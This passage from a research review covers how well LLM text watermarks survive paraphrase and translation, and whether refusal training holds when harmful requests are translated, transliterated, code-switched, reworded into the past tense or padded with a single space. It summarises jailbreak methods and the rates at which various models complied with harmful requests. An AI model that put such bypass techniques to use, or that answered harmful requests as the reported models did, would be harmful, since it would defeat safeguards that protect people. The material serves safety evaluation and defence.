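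### Getting the signal back

The last row of Mohamed and Gubri's results comes from a detector called STEAM. It translates a suspect text into other languages, runs the ordinary watermark detector on each version and keeps the highest score. If the model wrote in English, the English version will often contain many of the original token pairs. A search procedure chooses up to 20 of 133 languages to try, using their grammar and sounds to predict which will give high scores.

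STEAM raised the AUROC to at least 0.967 in all 17 languages. It also averaged 0.967 in a separate test where the researchers removed the original language from the list, because translation into a similar language restored enough of the signal. After two translations in a row, the average was 0.884. The translated text therefore still contained the information, but the ordinary detector could not use it because it checked for the wrong tokens.

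These AUROCs make STEAM look more reliable than it is. For French, its AUROC was 0.976, but it detected only 58 per cent of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Taking the highest of 20 scores also makes a false alarm more likely. A threshold of 4 is safe for one test, but over 20 independent tests it would give a false alarm on about one text in 1,600, so an operator has to set the threshold for the whole search.

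*Signature vs. Substance* (Guo, Smith and Uchendu, 2025) reported much worse results for watermarks under back-translation. It compared back-translation through French with paraphrase, using English text from the model OPT-1.3B.

| Watermark | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, paraphrase | AUROC, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Green list, weighted towards less predictable tokens (EWD) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
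| Unbiased watermark | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| SIR | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Detection of the plain green list was no better than guessing after back-translation, yet STEAM uses back-translation to restore the same type of watermark. The most likely explanation for the difference is the translator. Guo and colleagues used a multilingual version of Llama-3-8B, and a looser or less accurate translation preserves fewer of the original word sequences. STEAM's search and its corrections for each language probably help too. The green-list result also ranks paraphrase and back-translation in the opposite order from the benchmark by Piet and colleagues.

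### Watermarks tied to meaning

Two conditions described by He and colleagues must hold for a green token to stay green in translation. Suppose that, in the museum sentence, the model writes "museum closes" and the translator writes "musée ferme". The vocabulary split after "musée" must match the split after "museum", and "closes" and "ferme" must have the same colour. The ordinary green-list watermark satisfies neither condition.

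**SIR**, short for semantic invariant robust watermark, addresses the first. It uses an *embedding model*, which represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. SIR converts the embedding of the preceding text into a bias for every token in the vocabulary, and its developers trained this conversion to produce similar biases for passages with similar meanings. The original embedding model handled only English, so He and colleagues substituted a multilingual one.

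X-SIR adds the second condition. He et al. used a bilingual dictionary to link words that are translations of each other, then gave every word in a linked cluster the same bias. In their tests on Chinese and Japanese, this raised the AUROC by an average of 0.221 over SIR and the detection rate by 44.8 percentage points. But the relative error did not improve for French and German.

The reason is how tokenizers split words. A dictionary entry can join a cluster only if the whole word is a single token, and most whole-word tokens belong to the languages that dominate the tokenizer's training data. In Mohamed and Gubri's study, as few as 0.13 per cent of the Hebrew dictionary words were single tokens. The more whole-word tokens a language had, the better its watermark survived. Even after the researchers added Tamil to the dictionary, X-SIR's AUROC for Tamil was 0.560, slightly below the plain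 green list's 0.575.

Al Ghanim and colleagues detected X-SIR more easily after translation into English than after translation from English. They attribute the difference to clusters that group English words more consistently.

**Sentence-level schemes** such as k-SemStamp watermark whole sentences instead of individual tokens. The system embeds each finished sentence and checks whether it falls in an allowed region of the embedding space. If it doesn't, the model writes another candidate, up to a limit of 100 in the version that Schäfer and colleagues tested. Swapping in a synonym should rarely move a sentence into a different region, but generating repeated candidates is slow.

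**Dual embeddings** are the approach that Schäfer and colleagues introduced in June 2026. Their scheme, DEW, computes one embedding for the last few tokens and one for each candidate next token. It multiplies both by secret random matrices, so that outsiders can't predict the result, and measures the angle θ between them. The bias on the candidate's logit is

b = λ tanh(c√n · cos θ)

where n is the number of dimensions, c controls how quickly the bias levels off and λ is its maximum size. In text written without the key, √n · cos θ should average zero with a standard deviation of about 1. With λ = 2.5 and c = 0.5, a candidate one standard deviation above average gets a boost of about 1.2. The detector adds up the same biases for the tokens in the finished text. Replacing a word with a close synonym changes the angle only slightly, so the score falls gradually. In a green-list scheme, the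 synonym could just as easily be red.

To compare DEW with other schemes, Schäfer and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B write 200-token texts and GPT-4o-mini paraphrase or translate them. The table below covers seven of the 11 schemes. Its detection rates use a threshold that 5 per cent of unwatermarked English texts exceed. The quality column is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the watermarked text, minus the percentage in which it preferred the unwatermarked one.

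| Watermark | What sets the bias | Paraphrase | German | French | Quality | Seconds to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Exact tokens | 39.4% | 8.0% | 7.1% | −11.3 | 3.8 |
| SynthID-Text | Exact tokens | 60.7% | 6.1% | 6.9% | −0.2 | 4.3 |
| ATW | Meaning of preceding text | 89.0% | 9.1% | 2.1% | −4.8 | 10.2 |
| SIR | Meaning of preceding text | 83.8% | 50.5% | 46.9% | −26.1 | 7.2 |
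| X-SIR | Meaning of preceding text, with word clusters | 77.9% | 56.8% | 48.4% | −20.2 | 6.0 |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of whole sentence | 46.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% | +8.8 | 56.8 |
| DEW (λ = 2.5) | Meaning of preceding text and of each candidate token | 83.1% | 90.4% | 75.4% | −10.8 | 4.8 |

DEW did best under translation by a wide margin and added only about a second to generation time. At a stricter threshold, which 1 per cent of unwatermarked English texts exceed, its detection rates fell to 52.1 per cent in German and 29.9 per cent in French. A weaker setting, λ = 2, improved the quality score to −4.6 but lowered detection at the 5 per cent threshold to 85.7 per cent in German and 69.1 per cent in French.

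Watermarks based on meaning can still fail under translation. ATW, which applies a meaning-based bias only where the model's next token is hard to predict, was the best scheme under paraphrase but one of the worst under translation. An embedding that places two English sentences with the same meaning close together may place their German translation elsewhere. This would explain why ATW and k-SemStamp failed, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

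SIR and X-SIR often reduce text quality. In Al Ghanim and colleagues' tests, a judge model rated X-SIR's English text as good as or better than unwatermarked text in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for the green list. Quality also suffers when a model adds a watermark by rewording a finished text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found that making these watermarks strongly detectable lowers quality more in Spanish, French and Russian than in English.

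### The right threshold differs between languages

To measure detection rates for DEW and its rivals, Schäfer and colleagues translated only the watermarked texts into German and kept the English threshold, a weakness they acknowledge. The results therefore don't show how often unwatermarked German text would exceed that threshold, and part of DEW's 90.4 per cent could come from a shift that affects all German text. The opposite shift could explain why k-SemStamp flagged only 1.9 per cent of its German texts, when chance alone would flag about 5 per cent if the threshold still worked as intended.

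Such shifts can be large. In the Tamil texts that Mohamed and Gubri examined, a single token made up 21.5 per cent of all tokens, because the Llama 3 tokenizer splits Tamil characters into fragments that recur often. If that token is on a fixed green list and half of the remaining tokens are green, about 61 per cent of an unwatermarked text will be green. The z-score is then 3.0 at 200 tokens and 9.6 at 2,000, so the false alarm here gets worse as the text gets longer. STEAM corrects for this by replacing γ with the share of green tokens in 500 human-written texts in each language.

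Nemecek and colleagues found that the choice of threshold can cause missed detections even in text that was never translated. With the model Gemma and a single threshold for all 11 languages, the detector missed every Unigram text in every language. Yet the average AUROC was 0.986, so the signal was clearly present. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised the average detection rate from zero to 79.9 per cent. The same change raised the rate for X-SIR on the model Qwen from 21.5 to 79.4 per cent. The shared threshold did not always favour English, since for X-SIR on Qwen the detector caught 82 per cent of the watermarked texts in Hindi and 17 per cent in English.

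Detection was weaker for models trained to follow instructions, with an average rate below 70 per cent in 16 of 18 combinations of scheme and model. Separate thresholds also helped much less with these models. For example, they raised the detection rate for Unigram on Gemma only from 3.7 to 15.1 per cent.

### SynthID-Text

Google's Gemini models use a watermark called SynthID-Text, which works by *tournament sampling* (described in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, Park, Park et al., 2026). At each step, the system draws 2^m candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off in m knockout rounds. In each round, a function of the secret key and the recent tokens gives every candidate a value of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value in each pair wins, and a tie is decided at random. The last candidate left becomes the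 next token.

The detector calculates the same values for the finished text and averages them. Ordinary text should average 0.5. In a single round between two different candidates, the winner has a value of 1 unless both have 0, so it gets a 1 three times in four. Averaged over all possible keys, the two-candidate version leaves the probability of each next token unchanged, which helps explain the good quality scores. The values depend on the exact tokens, so replacing tokens changes them.

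Other researchers have tested SynthID-Text on generation in many languages, paraphrase, back-translation and full translation. Nemecek and colleagues detected an average of at least 99.7 per cent of watermarked texts across 11 languages when base models wrote them. Schäfer and colleagues set the detection threshold to allow 5 per cent false alarms, and detected 60.7 per cent of texts after paraphrase, 6.1 per cent after translation into German and 6.9 per cent after translation into French. Both translation figures are close to what false alarms alone would produce. Without tests on unwatermarked German and French, or on longer texts, it is unclear whether a faint signal survives translation.

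### What mathematical guarantees cover

Counting green tokens gives a simple guarantee against small edits. With a fixed green list, replacing one token lowers g by at most 1. In the 200-token example, 21 replacements can lower the count from 150 to no less than 129, which gives a z of 4.1, still above the threshold of 4. This holds even if the editor knows the key and replaces only green tokens. If the split depends on the preceding token, one replacement can affect two positions, so the guarantee covers only 10 replacements.

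This worst case is much stricter than the average case, in which randomly replacing 60 tokens would leave the fixed-list score at about 4.9. No such guarantee covers translation, which can replace all 200 tokens.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any scheme could promise more. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

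- The attacker can judge whether a text is a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes can reach the full range of good responses.

The proof treats the changes as a random walk among good responses. After enough steps, the text is almost independent of the original, so the detector flags it about as often as it flags other good responses that have no watermark. The argument holds however the watermark works and whether or not the attacker knows the key. Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on three existing language-model watermarks and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

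The first assumption concerns the quality of a response, not whether its content is preserved, so a walk that begins with one good essay on a topic can end with a different one. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, the theorem is about content-constrained attackers, who need only some text that serves their purpose. It doesn't rule out a watermark that survives every faithful translation of one particular essay. Such a watermark would have to depend entirely on meaning, and the results for SIR, X-SIR and DEW suggest that current schemes are well short of that.

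The theorem is weaker when a prompt has very few good answers, because the walk then has few other answers to move to. But this doesn't help watermark designers much, because a model with almost no choice of words can't embed much of a watermark.

The edit-distance guarantee and the impossibility theorem are compatible because the guarantee covers only a limited number of changes, while the theorem allows any number as long as the result is good. Other proofs in this field concern quality rather than robustness. For example, Park and colleagues prove that their tournament-based scheme preserves the average probability of each next token, but state that it has no inherent guarantee against paraphrase or translation.

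### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the content their systems produce. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission published a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to help providers meet the requirement. The code calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible.

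The Commission's explanation does not mention paraphrase or translation. A summary by the law firm PLMJ lists "translation" among the conditions a mark should withstand, but the word comes between "rotation" and "blurring of faces", so it may well mean shifting an image sideways. The list does not name paraphrase, although "modification" and "attempts to mask the origin of the content" are broad enough to cover both rewording and translation into another language.

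Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* reports that no single marking technique can currently meet all four requirements, so the code usually calls for at least two layers of marking. But the law firm Freshfields notes that free-form text needs only one layer because it can't carry metadata. If a provider uses a token-based watermark as that layer, little of it would remain detectable once someone translates the text.

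## Does refusal training hold when a request is reworded or translated?

Whether refusal training holds depends heavily on the model. Small open models that refuse a harmful request in English often comply when it is translated into Yoruba or Zulu, whereas most large commercial models now refuse the great majority of translated requests. The size of a change is a poor predictor of how much it weakens refusal. Some models are less safe in English than in Bengali, and one extra space can stop others from refusing at all.

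### Early results

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated the harmful instructions in AdvBench into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4. The model complied with fewer than 1 per cent of the English versions. For 79 per cent of the requests, it complied with at least one translation into a low-resource language (one with little training text), such as Zulu or Scottish Gaelic. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and found unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

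Rewording in English could work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned harmful requests into questions about how people did something in the past. GPT-4o answered 1 per cent of the requests when they were asked directly, and 88 per cent when each was tried with up to 20 past-tense rewordings. The future tense worked less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense requests once its training included examples of them.

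In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Varun and colleagues (2024) found that safety-trained models often answered ordinary-sounding questions closely related to a request they refused. This is a looser test than translation because a related question may not mean the same thing as the original request. Rewording a request in the past tense also changes its meaning slightly, although the answer can be just as harmful.

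Later models vary widely on these tests. In the next experiment, small open models from 2024 still comply with most AdvBench requests in Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, while most commercial models now give unsafe answers to only a few per cent of MultiJail prompts. The nearest recent figure for rewording is in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which reports 0.04 per cent compliance on a mixture of published and internally discovered jailbreaks. The card doesn't give a separate rate for past-tense requests.

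### Four changes in 18 languages

Minionese, the benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues, compares four changes to the same requests in each of the 18 languages: full translation, translationese, transliteration (such as Korean in Latin letters) and code-switching. The team took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and wrote a harmless partner for each, with the same structure and length. To produce translationese, which is text with the traces of repeated machine translation, they translated each prompt, translated it back into English, and translated it again. For code-switching, they translated only the words that distinguish the harmful prompt from its harmless partner.

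The languages fall into four resource tiers, from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in Tier 4. The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse. It includes only cases where the paper gives rates for at least two of the changes.

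| Language (tier) | Model | Translation | Translationese | Transliteration | Code-switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (2) | Aya | 14 | 51 | 98 | – |
| Hindi (3) | Llama | 15 | 48 | 99 | – |
| Yoruba (4) | Llama | 100 | – | – | 82 |
| Zulu (4) | Llama | 97 | – | – | 85 |
| Yoruba (4) | Qwen | 75 | – | 0 | – |
| Scottish Gaelic (4) | Qwen | 90 | – | 0 | – |

Translating requests weakened refusal more in languages with less training text. On average, Llama complied with about 8 per cent of requests in Tier 1 languages and nearly 80 per cent in Tier 4, where Qwen averaged about 55 per cent and Aya about 35. A model can learn enough of a language from ordinary text to answer requests in it, even if its safety training included few examples of it. But a language's tier is a poor predictor of compliance. Hindi and Swahili are both in Tier 3, yet Llama complied with 15 per cent of the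 Hindi requests, while Qwen and Aya complied with 96 and 95 per cent of the Swahili ones.

**Translationese** often weakened refusals more than a single translation did, especially in mid-resource languages. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the extra round trip moves the wording away from phrases the model recognizes as harmful. Repeated translation can also change the meaning, which may make some requests milder. If so, part of the rise from 14 to 51 per cent in Korean would not be a failure of refusal.

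**Transliteration** produced the highest compliance rates in languages that normally use a non-Latin script. When requests were written in Latin letters, Llama complied with 97 per cent of those in Chinese and 99 per cent of those in Hindi, and Aya complied with 84 per cent of those in Arabic. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters every day, so the Hindi result also matters for ordinary use, not just deliberate attacks. This compliance is probably because the models can still interpret the text, but it no longer resembles the examples they were trained to refuse.

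The zeros for Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic are harder to explain. Both languages already use the Latin alphabet, so the team's conversion into Latin characters should have left them almost unchanged. Yet Qwen complied with 90 per cent of the translated Gaelic prompts and none of the "transliterated" ones. Russian is another exception, since it has a non-Latin script but Qwen's rate for romanized Russian was 48 points below its English baseline. That implies an English baseline of at least 48 per cent, which is surprisingly high for plain AdvBench requests. The near-total failures in Korean, Hindi and Chinese are therefore more reliable findings than the general rule that script determines the result.

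Compliance with **code-switched** prompts varied least between tiers. Aya complied with 62 per cent of them in both Yoruba and Zulu, and 42 per cent in Guaraní. The team thinks that mixing languages disrupts how a model identifies the language of a prompt, but they did not test this directly. A simpler possible explanation is that the English frame specifies what kind of text to write, while the only harmful words are in a language the model handles poorly. If the model misses their meaning, it may write a harmless letter or article, which would still count as a success for the attacker.

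That problem affects the whole benchmark, because any coherent answer counted as compliance unless the guard model WildGuard labeled it a refusal. The coherence check covered an answer's language, encoding and length, but not whether it addressed the request. Nawal and colleagues' small models often failed to understand requests in low-resource languages, so some of the Tier 4 "compliance" in Minionese may be confusion. The rates measure how often the models didn't refuse, and probably overstate how much they helped with harmful requests.

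The team also reports a sharp drop in refusals between Tiers 2 and 3. They classified each combination of language and change by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. Llama mostly refused in 75 per cent of Tier 2 combinations and 31 per cent of Tier 3 combinations. Qwen fell from 88 to 50 per cent and Aya from 75 to 31 per cent. With four languages and four changes, each of these tiers has only 16 combinations, so one difficult language, such as Swahili, can move the result by 25 points. The paper also says Aya complied in 95 per cent of Tier 4 combinations, which is inconsistent with its 35 per cent average under translation and its zeros under transliteration.

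### Is the model, the language or the request at fault?

A refusal rate can't show whether a failure comes from a weak model, a difficult language or an awkward request. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied *item response theory* to refusals. Exam boards use this statistical method to estimate both pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the study, models took the place of pupils, harmful prompts took the place of questions, and a safe response counted as a right answer.

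Their formula for the chance of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general safety
- δ, how much safer or less safe this model is in this language
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language
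- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose α is 1, a model's θ is 3 and a prompt's β is 1. The chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88 per cent. If Swahili has a γ of 0.5, the chance falls to 82 per cent in Swahili. If the prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

The pattern of failures shows which term is responsible. If every model does worse on nearly every Swahili prompt, γ is high. If only one model does worse, its δ is low. If the models fail on one prompt, that prompt has a high τ. Different combinations of values can still fit the same results, so the researchers picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all the languages and held τ close to zero for those. For the rest, they assumed that most values of τ were small.

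Zhang and colleagues tested 16 closed models on the 315 MultiJail prompts in all ten languages. They ran the models with different randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total, and collected ten responses to every prompt from each configuration, or 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them.

| Model family | Unsafe responses, lowest to highest configuration | Configurations least safe in English |
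|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | None |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | None |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

GPT models usually gave unsafe responses most often in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the earlier studies. Grok showed the opposite pattern, with 22.0 per cent unsafe responses in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. The gap was wider for its configurations without a reasoning step, which had 35.4 per cent in English and 18.8 per cent in Bengali.

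Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. This count overstates how common the reversal is, because the 20 Grok and DeepSeek configurations probably represent only five models. But the reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, XSafety, this time including eight GPT configurations.

Incomprehension doesn't fully explain why Grok's answers to the Bengali requests looked safe. The researchers classified only 2.2 per cent of Grok's safe responses as incomprehension, and after they corrected for these, English was still 6 to 9 points less safe than the low-resource languages. They don't know the cause. The fitted values show that Grok's main weakness is not specific to one language. Its configurations without reasoning had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations. On a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0, those values correspond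 to a 41 and a 72 per cent chance of a safe response.

The values of τ show where individual prompts become harder. In Javanese, 44 per cent of the prompts outside the fixed set had a τ larger than the language's overall effect, and in Swahili 34 per cent did. In the other seven languages, the share ranged from 17 to 27 per cent. Large values of τ were more common for prompts about theft and weapons than for prompts about abstract subjects such as discrimination.

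Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, but a few bad translations produced some of the most extreme values. One turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Answering this is harmless, but a judge could mark the answer unsafe if it evaluates it against the original request. Native speakers checked 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11 per cent. Of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values, they judged that 12 contained a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in the other language.

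The formula also predicts results that the researchers left out when fitting it. Its AUROC was 0.940 on randomly omitted cases, compared with 0.896 for a baseline that used the average for the same prompt in the same language. When they left out a whole language, the formula reached 0.875. For a new model family, the baseline did better than the formula, at 0.863 against 0.834, so the method is more useful for diagnosing known models than for predicting how safe a new developer's model will be.

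Responses in low-resource languages also varied more between repeated attempts, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the next try. Most studies test each request only once and would miss this.

### How far can we trust the graders?

Both experiments relied on AI judges. A government-run test is a useful check because people graded the answers in every language. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries tested the open models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They counted a response as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of English.

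The gap between languages was therefore much smaller than in Minionese, partly because the test included no language as low-resource as Yoruba or Guaraní. Results also depended on the type of harm. Prompts that tried to override the model's instructions succeeded most often outside English, and at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of them in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. For requests about private information, English scored 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below on the other. Responses that were acceptable in English but not in Cantonese were about as common as the reverse.

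The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Errors of that size could create or hide the whole difference between two languages. The most common cause was that the judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with people more often, on 93 to 97 per cent of a sample of 300 responses, although the graders read most of the non-English ones through Google Translate. The large gap they found for Grok is probably real, but differences of a point or two between the safer model families may not be.

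### Small changes that do large damage

If larger changes were always harder for refusal training, a typo should matter less than a translation. Several results contradict this.

Even a single added space can make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) added a space to the end of the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message. Most of the eight open models they tested then answered harmful requests at very high rates, although the requests themselves were unchanged. Tokenizers usually join a space to the word that follows it, so a space by itself is an unusual token. Lin and colleagues found that the contexts in which lone spaces appear in training text encourage models to write a list, and that this tendency overrode the training to refuse.

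Users of a hosted chatbot normally can't edit its template, so this failure mainly concerns people who run open models themselves and developers who make formatting mistakes. But invisible changes also matter for agent guards, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger's spacing placebo showed.

Misspelling can also have a large effect. In *"Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun"*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) mixed Hindi and English, spelled sensitive words by their sound, and reported success rates as high as 99 per cent for text generation. A reader who sounds out "diskrimineshun" will recognize the word, but its tokens rarely appear in discussions of discrimination. The model can recover the meaning from context even though the prompt lacks the tokens that safety training linked to refusal. Because these prompts combined misspelling with other changes, the 99 per cent doesn't measure the effect of spelling alone.

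Minionese reports a similar case, in which Aya complied with 62 per cent of code-switched requests in Yoruba and Zulu, even though code-switching leaves much of the prompt in English. Its average for full translations into Tier 4 languages was about 35 per cent. Llama complied more often with full translations than with code-switched requests in both Yoruba and Zulu. The number of changed tokens doesn't predict these results well. It seems to matter more which tokens change and whether the model's safety training included similar text.

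### What do developers report about frontier models?

Most of the largest failures come from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Much of the evidence on the strongest commercial models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their new models.

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It used the same seven languages for Claude Opus 5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 (*System Card*, 2026). The table gives the share of responses that facilitated the harm, first for the model alone and then with the instructions it receives on claude.ai. The last column shows how often the model on claude.ai refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

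| Model | Harmful responses, model alone | Harmful responses, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

The low rates in the last column show that the models don't achieve safety by refusing everything. Anthropic left out the additional safeguards it runs around its models and deliberately graded harshly. In many of the failures, advice meant to make drug use safer included too much practical detail.

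These figures pool all seven languages, so they can hide a weak result in one of them. If a model received equal numbers of prompts in each language and responded safely to 98 per cent in six of them and 75 per cent in the seventh, its overall score would be 94.7 per cent, almost exactly what Fable 5.1 scored without the website's instructions. There is no sign that Fable has such a weakness, and *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes only minimal differences between the seven languages.

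xAI, the developer of Grok, tests harmful requests in English and in translations into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives an answer rate of 7 per cent with reasoning and 5 per cent without. For Grok 4.6, xAI reports 0.93 per cent. The improvement may be real, but the prompts may have changed, and the newer figure may include the effects of instructions and filters around the model. Since the score combines all six languages, it also doesn't show whether Grok is still less safe in English.

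Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives even less detail. It reports multilingual safety as a change of about 0.1 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro, so readers can't tell how often either model failed.

The choice of languages limits these tests further. All of xAI's languages are in the top two tiers of Minionese, as are all of Anthropic's except Hindi, which is in Tier 3. Neither set includes a Tier 4 language, and neither developer describes testing romanized or code-switched requests. The small open models failed most often under these conditions. The low rates in the system cards are good evidence about ordinary requests in major languages, but they don't show how the same models would respond to requests in Zulu, Guaraní or romanized Hindi.

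The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI safety, recommends reporting results separately by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by method of attack, and reporting how much graders disagree. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a low failure rate in the product may come from a filter that catches what the model would have answered.

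## Does a model still represent a translated request as harmful?

The answer seems to depend on how obvious the harm is. In languages with little training text, a model's activations usually still separate blatantly harmful requests from everyday ones, even when the model answers both. The activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording much less well.

When a model refuses a request in English but answers the same request in Swahili, it may not represent the Swahili version as harmful, or it may represent it as harmful and answer anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, although the first calls for more or better safety data and the second for a repair to how the model uses that representation. Telling them apart requires examining the model's internals, which is hard to do well. The same paper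 tried to settle the question with a transferred probe, but the team withdrew the result.

### Harmfulness as a direction

To find a *harmfulness direction*, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through a model and record the activations at one layer and one token, usually the last. Each prompt x gives a long list of numbers, h(x). If μ_H is the average list for the harmful prompts and μ_N the average for the harmless ones, the direction is

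v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The harmfulness score of a prompt is its projection onto this direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose each list had two numbers instead of thousands, with averages of (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). Harmful prompts then score 5.8 on average and harmless ones 0.8. A translated harmful request with activations of (3, 1) would score 3.0, slightly closer to the harmless average.

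The scores show whether the model's activations contain information that separates the two groups. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers add or remove some of the direction while the model runs and see whether it refuses more or less often.

### Is it a direction for harm or for refusal?

Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a difference between their average internal activations on the two could reflect the harm, the coming refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by looking at exceptions, such as harmful requests that the model answered. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed template text after the request. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled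 other harmful requests at the first position, but resembled other answered requests at the second.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* then added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader noted that answering "No" is not a refusal to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may just make the model more likely to produce words associated with refusal. If so, it would favour "No" however the model judged the request.

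Zhao and colleagues found that some English jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. So a model can represent an English request as harmful and still answer it. The question is whether translation has the same effect.

### The case that the model registers the harm

The most extensive evidence comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), which tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, grouped into tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Each language had 572 harmful test prompts, mostly blunt instructions from collections such as AdvBench, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Google Translate produced the non-English versions.

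On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. They refused only about 10 per cent of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. Gemma refused 70.3 per cent of harmful prompts in those languages, Llama 32.5 per cent and Qwen 28.8 per cent.

The team calculated one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many of those where the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages but mostly stayed above harmless ones, much like the earlier example in which translation moved the scores but kept their ranking. Adding some of the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource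 ones.

If the scores have only shifted, a few examples should be enough to correct the threshold. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a classifier that used the harmfulness score. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved its accuracy. With so few examples, correcting the threshold usually worked better than calculating a new direction from them.

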